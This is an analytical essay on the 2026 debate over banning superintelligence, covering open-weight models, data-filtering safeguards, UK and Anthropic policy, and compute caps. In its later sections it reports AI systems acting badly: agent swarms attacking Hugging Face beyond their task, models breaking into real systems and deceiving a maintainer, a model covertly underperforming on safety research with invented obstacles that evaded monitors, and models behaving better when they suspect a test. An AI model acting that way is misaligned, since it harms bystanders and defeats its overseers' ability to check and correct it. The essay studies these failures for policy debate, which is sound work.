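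This objection applies even more strongly to Miotti's plan from the same year than to its intended target, since MAGIC would have given one laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. It has less force against ControlAI's draft bill, which would let nobody, including the state, own a superintelligence. The objection still has some merit for AI below superintelligence, because a law that deterred small publishers would leave more of the market to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, an outcome Leahy presumably does not want.

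Howard and Leahy also make opposite assumptions about whether people could control a powerful model. Howard fears what its owners would do with it, which makes sense only if they can control it. Leahy believes that beyond a certain level of capability they cannot, and that distributing such a system would give nobody any power. Both could be right, Howard about models like GPT-4 and Leahy about systems that can overpower their makers.

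Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability research at EleutherAI, argued against the pause that Leahy had endorsed. In her September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she wrote that researchers learn to align models by working with real ones, so a pause would cut off the feedback they needed and might push development towards less careful countries. In *AI Is Easy to Control*, published that November, she and Quintin Pope pointed out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network and test it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a human brain. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

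Belrose and Pope are right about access, and open weights extend that access to outsiders. But developers can read every weight without knowing what the weights mean, which was Leahy's point when he compared growing a program to writing one. Anyone who has the weights can also change them, so if a developer made a model safe by adjusting its weights, a stranger can try to reverse the adjustment.

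On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny had usually made technology safer.

### The replies of 2026

The signatories of the July 2026 letter took up that argument with more evidence available. They wrote that closed models also fail and are breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In the version Microsoft (2026) posted in August, they compared open models to open-source software, whose users have found that transparency can protect them better than secrecy.

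The comparison with open-source software works for finding flaws but less well for fixing them. When someone finds a hole in a program, its maintainers issue a patch that protects everyone who installs it. The developer of an open model that is found to help people make weapons can also publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

The signatories are more persuasive about defence against hackers. *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's news digest Data Points, describes how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, stole cloud credentials and reached several of its internal clusters. Safeguards on AI models did not stop the attacker, but they did hinder Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model running on its own machines, because the other models available to it refused to process the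 attacker's material.

Amodei replied to the letter on behalf of Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open weights as a category, but he doubted that broad access generally helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model, he said, might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions case by case. Anthropic sells access to closed models and so gains from any doubt about open ones, just as NVIDIA gains from open models by selling chips to people who run them. Still, the Hugging Face case does not contradict his argument, because people can repair a network much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

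Defenders also say that a new open model adds little to what criminals can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should measure this marginal risk against existing tools such as search engines, and found that most studies of misuse had not done so. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested Kimi K3 and found its hacking skills far behind those of frontier models, The Decoder reported. But Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 465* that the same institute had found the gap between leading open and closed models in these skills shrank during 2026.

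Even a lag of a few months is useful against ordinary crime, because defenders can use the best closed models to repair their software before attackers get anything comparable for free. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, wants to rely on this lag. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes releasing models in stages and helping defenders prepare, while the company investigates whether developers can separate dangerous skills from general intelligence. But if a model can take over the world, as Leahy imagines a superintelligence could, a few months' delay before the public gets a copy makes no difference.

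Within the movement that fears extinction from AI, the letter has fewer critics than its supporters suspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that no one has admitted to leading the opposition. It treats an AI takeover as a reason to act early, but hacking with open models as a problem governments can handle as it arises. That division seems sensible, since societies recover from cyberattacks. It also suggests that ControlAI needs to show that hacking skill leads to superintelligence, because its draft bill treats that skill as a sign that superintelligence is approaching.

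### Whether open models speed up the race

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and personally favours open models, has called them "inherently decelerationist". Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes the remark in a discussion of how open models threaten the frontier companies' business. Those companies pay for their next model partly with what they earn, or expect to earn, from the current one. If customers can get something nearly as good for much less, investors have less reason to fund another enormous training run.

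This is the best reply to the campaigners' claim that open releases feed the race, and it comes from someone whose employer would lose by it. It holds only if open models follow the frontier without advancing it. Kimi K3 may be such a model. According to The Decoder, its weakness in hacking and mathematics could mean that Moonshot relied on distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. In that case, an open developer depends on the closed companies and would slow down with them.

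Rivalry between governments could cancel the effect. A Chinese model that alarms Washington may help American companies more by increasing their political support than it hurts them by reducing their sales. No one has yet measured either influence well, and Leahy and Ball are both guessing.

### The Deep Ignorance study

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper published in August 2025, is the most useful experiment on the campaigners' second point, that users can strip out any safeguard. It tested whether a model would stay safe if it had never learned the dangerous material. The researchers came from EleutherAI (the collective Leahy helped to start), the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

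The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. It trained some models on all the data. For the others, it removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and the team then used a small language model to select which of those to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

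The filtered models did very badly on questions about dangerous biology but matched the other models on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked them, as a malicious user might, by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this attack as models with safeguards added after training.

That result is evidence against the claim that every safeguard is easy to remove, but it has limits. The attackers used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and a government or a rich criminal could use far more. The models took around 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the threshold for ControlAI's training licence, and a much larger model might infer what the filters had removed. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when given it, for example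 through a search tool. The team concluded that developers would need other defences as well.

ControlAI's draft bill would make this method compulsory by requiring developers to screen their training data "by reasonable automated or systematic means" for material likely to improve a precursor skill. *Deep Ignorance* shows that developers could do this cheaply for biological weapons, at least with small models. The other precursor skills are harder to filter out because the relevant material is spread throughout ordinary text. A model learns to break into computers largely from the texts that teach it to program, and it could pick up manipulation from novels, advertising and advice columns. Filtering out all of that would make the model a much less useful product.

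The draft also requires developers to manage such related abilities but doesn't say how, and no experiment comparable to *Deep Ignorance* has shown that anyone can remove a model's hacking ability without also removing its ability to program. This matters more for open models. A company with a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can monitor what customers do, whereas the publisher of an open model has to rely on the model lacking the dangerous ability.

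*Deep Ignorance* therefore supports defenders of open weights who want to publish models under conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes such conditions, with tiers of openness that depend on how safe a model has proved and where people would use it. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* gives less support to anyone who wants to publish everything. It also barely addresses the fear of superintelligence, because ignorance of virology would not stop a system that could do its own research.

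### The spread of Chinese models

American AI companies generally keep the weights of their best models private, while many Chinese companies publish theirs, with their government's encouragement. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2026.

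The investment firm a16z says that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, and its users probably favor open models more than most people do. Because a16z invests in AI and wants the US government to support American open models, it has reason to make the Chinese lead look large. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026.

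The campaigners can use these figures to show how quickly copies spread beyond anyone's control. The figures also show how little a British or American law could do alone, because a ban on domestic publishers would give foreign ones more of the market. Defenders of open weights draw this second conclusion, as does NVIDIA, whose letter is about American leadership as much as safety. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that licensing and vague liability rules already burden open developers most, because closed developers can more easily show that they control their models.

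Concern about China has also turned some American officials against open weights. Astral Codex Ten reports that parts of the Trump administration lean against them but have not explicitly asked for a full ban. These officials would be unreliable allies for ControlAI, because someone who objects mainly to a model's country of origin might be happy for American companies to publish powerful weights.

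### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test part of the disagreement by repeating *Deep Ignorance* with a model near the frontier, filtering material on hacking as well as biology out of the training data, and letting attackers use 1% or more of the original training budget. If the model still lacked the filtered knowledge and remained useful, a regulator could reasonably allow publication on that condition. If the attackers restored all of that knowledge in a week, the campaigners would be right that the safeguards on open models are temporary.

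Better records would help show how much open models contribute to ordinary misuse. Police and security companies could report which models criminals had used and whether a closed model or a search engine would have served as well. The AI Security Institute could keep publishing the gap between open and closed models for each dangerous skill. Mishcon de Reya suggests that this distance from the frontier matters more than openness itself, and officials can measure it. Investment figures after large open releases would give some indication of whether Ball or Leahy is right about the race.

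The fear of extinction is much harder to test this way. Defenders who think people will be able to control superhuman AI see each release as a way to share power, while campaigners who doubt that control is possible see another attempt at something fatal. To change the campaigners' minds, somebody would have to build a system whose limits held even after strangers with the weights tried to remove them. Conjecture spent its last years working on systems with known limits, but it is closing without having produced one that could pass that test.

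## Whether the danger warrants a ban or lighter regulation

Nobody has built a general-purpose AI system with limits that are sure to hold, and few of the campaign's opponents in government or industry claim otherwise. British ministers consider loss of control worth studying, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of it in public, but both the ministers and Amodei reject a ban.

### The British government's reasons

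Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised superintelligence in the House of Lords on 26 January 2026. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that people still disagreed about what it was and whether anyone could build it, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hunt pointed out that the head of MI5 had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control, and that nothing stopped companies from developing superintelligence. Lloyd answered that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI "at the point of use" because it has so many applications.

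Under that approach, the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices and the data-protection regulator handles AI that processes personal information. Each knows its own field and can tell a harmful product from a useful one. The government also avoids having to define a criminal offence around a technology whose definition it considers unsettled.

Hansard (2026) records that Lord Leong, answering for the government in February, accepted that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. He promised to legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation. He also said that the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against "clear red lines", including deception and a model's ability to copy itself. A developer whose model fails one of these tests has broken no law, so these are not red lines in the campaigners' sense. In July a peer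 complained that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it, according to Westminster Brief. The minister replied that AI needed rules specific to each context, and that the government would act if it found gaps in the law.

By 15 September the government had said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan, the AI minister, said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

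Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies anything else, the owners can sue, but the state is unlikely to prosecute. Getty, the picture agency, sued Stability AI for training on its images but dropped that claim because there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

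Narayan's argument about data centres was stronger. The leading developers train their models elsewhere, so a British ban would stop very little at first, and its sponsors value it largely as a step towards a treaty. For the same reason, a ban on superintelligence alone would place little burden on Britain. The rules on precursors in ControlAI's draft would be more burdensome because they could affect security firms and small developers. That is a better reason for ministers to object than the ones they have offered.

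A more basic weakness of regulation at the point of use is that it will come too late if the danger from superintelligence arises while a company is developing it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. No hospital, bank or school had adopted them, so no sector's regulator was responsible for them. Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and then to develop a global code. Such a code could cover development, but he mentions no prohibition in describing it.

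### Anthropic's option to pause

Anthropic came closer to the campaigners' language in June 2026. In the post *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that alignment research and institutions could keep up. Some journalists took this as a demand for a slowdown, as in Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*.

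ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published the following week, points out that Anthropic had asked only for an option, calls Anthropic's wording deliberately vague and concludes that companies will not lead a slowdown. Amadori says he, Miotti and Alfour published it and a companion essay a few hours before Amodei released a long essay on AI policy.

ControlAI read the post correctly. The option it described commits nobody to anything, because Anthropic attached conditions that no company could meet alone. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and Anthropic admitted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Futurism reported.

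In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. His company, Anthropic, proposed fairly modest legal duties alongside the essay: frontier developers would publish test results and regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. Amadori objected that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment.

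Governments can act against a particular model without banning superintelligence. The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release that June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. But the model was already finished and in public use by then, so the episode does not rebut Amadori's argument.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In January Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised people who discussed AI risk in a quasi-religious way and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By September he thought the evidence had changed. Many people in the industry already agreed. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a list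 that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed individual agents so the group could succeed. The attack did little damage, but Amodei argued that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could be catastrophic, and that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

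He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that it is being kept.

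Under the plan, companies would keep training more capable models but take enough time to make each one safe. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, which resembles the way banks sometimes work with embedded supervisors. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to the plan within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a sceptical blog post that calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

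Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Leahy signed the open letter asking for one. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can examine these faults directly in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

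The campaigners could use this analogy against Amodei. If a superintelligence differs from today's models as much as people differ from bacteria, another year of studying today's models will teach researchers little about it. Amodei has to assume the dangerous faults show up early, in a form people can recognise.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but he objected on political grounds to letting the industry police itself, least of all under the company that was winning the race. On this point he is close to Leahy. In his later essay, Amodei partly meets the objection by asking for a law.

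### A speed limit for AI that improves AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing of the frontier in general. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

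Anthropic also slowed down a little. It delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and Amodei may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress on safety and security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

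Suppose a company finishes a new leading model every 60 days and immediately uses it to help build the next one. A 14-day wait before each model could be used would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and slow the company by about a fifth. A 60-day wait would halve its speed. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

ControlAI's prediction that companies would not lead a slowdown now looks too strong. Anthropic paused some training and evaluations around the start of September after finding that agents had acted without authorisation, and OpenAI had paused work in August, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). But these pauses have lasted weeks, whereas ControlAI wants a prohibition.

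The two sides are closer on substance than that suggests. Amodei says companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all", and ControlAI's draft bill would make much of the same work a crime. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither proposal is a ban, because the limits could rise as developers learned more.

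### How long control would take

Amodei's critics say that he has not argued for his main assumption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need a deal with China.

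Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose position lies between Amodei's and the campaigners'. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. In July his organisation proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, with companies in several countries approaching it slowly under verification. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, according to Axios' *First look*.

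Much of the argument is therefore about how many years the work will take. Amodei hopes for great progress in one or two extra years, and the AI Futures Project allows about a decade. *A Narrow Path* asked for 20 years, and Leahy thinks in terms of generations. Someone who accepts Amodei's figure has little need for a ban, but a delay of generations would in practice be a ban for everyone now alive.

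A long delay would also do harm. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. This is a reason to prefer lighter rules even if a ban would work, though a weaker one for anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that governments should plan around superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's very good performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its much weaker performance on open-ended tasks. They take the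 automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. This work has a great practical advantage over a ban because it does not require agreement about superintelligence. A hospital that can keep running after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. Overpowering a government also seems likely to be mostly open-ended work. If so, the gap they describe gives people more time than progress in mathematics and programming would suggest.

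The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for their view of speed. Organisations take years to adopt new software, but the agents in this attack caused trouble before anyone had adopted them. The aftermath fits their argument better, since the damage was small and the company recovered. But such resilience helps only if people can still repair things afterwards, and the campaigners say people could not do so after losing to a superintelligence.

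### Attacks on real systems

*The Compendium* says that nobody is likely to solve alignment in time, while Amodei thinks careful developers can improve their control from one model to the next. For gradual improvement to work, developers must notice when a model misbehaves, and the harm must be small enough that they can try again. They must also fix the fault before much more capable models arrive, and the fix must work on those models too. Some evidence on these conditions emerged in 2026.

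Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things. Anthropic's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

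A more troubling case occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Training had evidently taught it the right answer without making it act accordingly, much as Leahy had said about training a dog.

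These incidents show that present methods produce models that sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a task. They do not show models trying to escape human control in general, and the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases were doing hacking exercises they had been assigned. But the campaigners' argument has never depended on malice, and it would still hold if a superintelligence had the same disregard for bystanders.

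### Noticing the faults

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. This is encouraging for those who hope to improve control gradually, because developers can study and correct behavior they can see. But a model that acts on the belief that it is in an exercise has little reason to hide anything, which weakens the evidence. The finding also doesn't cover the institute's case, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty".

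In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a fault that was much harder to see: its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

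The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The drop is therefore poor evidence of a hostile plan, but better evidence against relying on AI to make AI safe, which is how the companies hope to speed up safety research. It also gives some support to the doubt in *The Compendium* that people could check such work.

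### Whether control is improving

When the AI Security Institute repeated its scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have made them better behaved, or they may behave better when they suspect a test, and the repeated scenario cannot distinguish between these explanations. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between safety and capabilities research, but a gap appeared in the newer model and grew during training. OpenAI has not found the exact cause. Newer models are therefore not reliably easier to control, even when companies try to make them so.

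Containment has improved more clearly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live connection and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI also requires safety cases, which *A Narrow Path* proposed for all developers, and has built itself something like the kill switch Miotti wanted in 2023.

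These measures would probably have prevented several of the summer's incidents. They are also easier to check than a model's intentions, because an outside evaluator can see whether a machine has an internet connection. OpenAI's continual testing of the containment deserves less confidence, because it uses the company's strongest models, and a model that quietly does poor safety work could miss a weakness or fail to report it.

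Developers also have less time to correct each fault. METR, given access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Later that month OpenAI published records of its base models' error in predicting unseen text, from which METR calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

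Neither measurement shows how dangerous the models are. A model that predicts text better is not proportionately better at overpowering anyone, and METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns a kind of task that Kapoor and colleagues agree AI excels at. But the measurements support Amodei's case for slowing down, and they make a 14-day wait look very short. For the company with a 60-day cycle in the earlier example, even a 60-day wait would at most cancel the doubling that METR estimated.

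Nobody can yet test whether today's corrections would work on a superintelligence. Each time a safeguard works on the best available model, researchers have some reason to expect it to work on the next one, but less if that model is much more capable or can recognise the test. Likewise, faults in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5 do not prove that later training methods will leave the same faults in a superintelligence. The evidence of 2026 supports the campaigners' claim that developers lack reliable control now, but it does not establish their stronger claim that superintelligence built with present methods would escape by default.

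Amodei's promise to stop would be more useful if he named in advance a result that would make him do so, such as a leading model that still deceives its monitors after a year of work on the problem. Campaigners could likewise say how many successive models would have to remain under control before they reconsidered a ban.

### Estimates of extinction risk

No one can run an experiment that would settle the debate, so people on both sides cite expert opinion. The experts' answers vary greatly depending on who is asked and what they are asked.

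| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 people attending a summit of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
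| Forecasters with good records in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The first group is the most alarmed, but its members were also the most likely to be, because people who think the danger is small seldom become leaders in AI safety. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the results include only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Even so, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

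The question also covered outcomes other than extinction and did not specify a cause. One respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A researcher discussing the results gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about one time in four. Together, those figures imply about a 9% risk of extinction.

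The other groups have their own biases. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. These researchers know the technology but have careers in it, and most of those invited did not reply. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the tournament, which had 169 participants. Its best forecasters had proved themselves on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and that record may not predict their skill over a century. The middle 90% of nonzero answers from all the experts and forecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Both studies predate the acceleration METR measured. Trent reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within ten years. Hubinger is only one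 person, and his job is to look for such dangers.

Whether to ban superintelligence depends on how much pacing would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 25% but thinks pacing would remove nine-tenths of it is left with 2.5%, and so has less reason to want a ban than someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks pacing would achieve nothing.

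## Whether a ban could be enforced

A ban would also leave some risk, because it would protect people only as far as governments could enforce it. In late 2025, about 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal article that reports the figure, raises the usual objection that prohibition seldom stops a technology by itself and may drive it underground or offshore.

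Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI tried to show what such a prohibition would look like in practice. They presented their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). MIRI proposes stricter limits on training runs than ControlAI does. The researchers think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

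### Drawing a line nobody can see

ControlAI's draft bill for the UK bans AI that could defeat the authorities of a state. The only direct way to test for that ability is to let a system try, and if it succeeded, the regulator could no longer enforce the ban. Testers can build a copy of a hospital's network and see whether a model breaks into it, but they would learn little about how the model would fare against an army. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

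The campaigners respond by proposing to act earlier, against the precursors to superintelligence. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a driver who cannot see the edge should brake. This is a good reason to stop early, but it does not show where to stop, and any limit set well short of the danger will look arbitrary to the people it restricts.

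Some of those people will have no interest in superintelligence. Suppose a university group finds a way to halve the compute needed to train models that read X-rays. If the method also works for language models, it would do the same for every frontier training run, and months may pass before the group or a regulator realises this.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI in this way. Developers training medium-sized models could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat a new method as evidence of illegal research. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and hope the ban would do little damage outside AI, even if it must be "somewhat broad within AI".

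ControlAI's draft is less restrictive. It mostly lets human researchers look for better algorithms but forbids them to hand the search over to AI. The X-ray group could continue its work, but so could everyone else who is making powerful models cheaper to train.

A research ban would also face a constitutional problem in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) recommends that the government classify dangerous research and require approval for dangerous development. But courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid publication in advance, so officials would have to convince a judge that misaligned AI fits one of the narrow exceptions.

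### Why compute caps are attractive

Chips are much easier to regulate than ideas. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Most of the designs come from NVIDIA. Scher guesses that about three factories make the crucial component, so inspectors could in principle count the chips as they leave. Data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of a large one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite pictures.

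Regulators can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins and check the figure afterwards, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which could not afford a run that large. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a model's abilities also depend on its training data and algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals since 2023, still proposes a compute threshold with strict oversight above it.

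### How a cap erodes

A fixed cap weakens every year as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer who obeys a cap of 10^24 operations for three years can then train a model equivalent to one that would have taken

10^24 × 6 × 6 × 6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

with the methods available when the cap began. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold gains, which makes a large difference within a few years.

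| Years under a cap of 10^24 | Equivalent at the start, with sixfold gains | Equivalent at the start, with threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

Developers can reach the frontier with less computation than many people assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If governments imposed a cap of 10^24 now and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 run within the cap in a little over two and a half years. The cap would delay the next Claude model, but by far less than the 20 years that *A Narrow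 Path* asks for.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell from a model's performance whether its developer broke a compute limit, so someone has to inspect the machines.

Small clusters would also become a problem. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Working at half their top speed, 16 such chips perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second and need four years to perform 10^24 operations. If the operations needed to train an equally capable model fell sixfold each year, after three years it would take only 4.6 × 10^21, which the same chips would finish in a week. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that governments might be unable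 to monitor them and should not do so anyway.

### Whether the gains would continue

Algorithmic gains might slow under a cap. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some improvements show up only in large models, which nobody could legally train. Distillation would yield less because there would be fewer large models to learn from, and investors would presumably lose interest.

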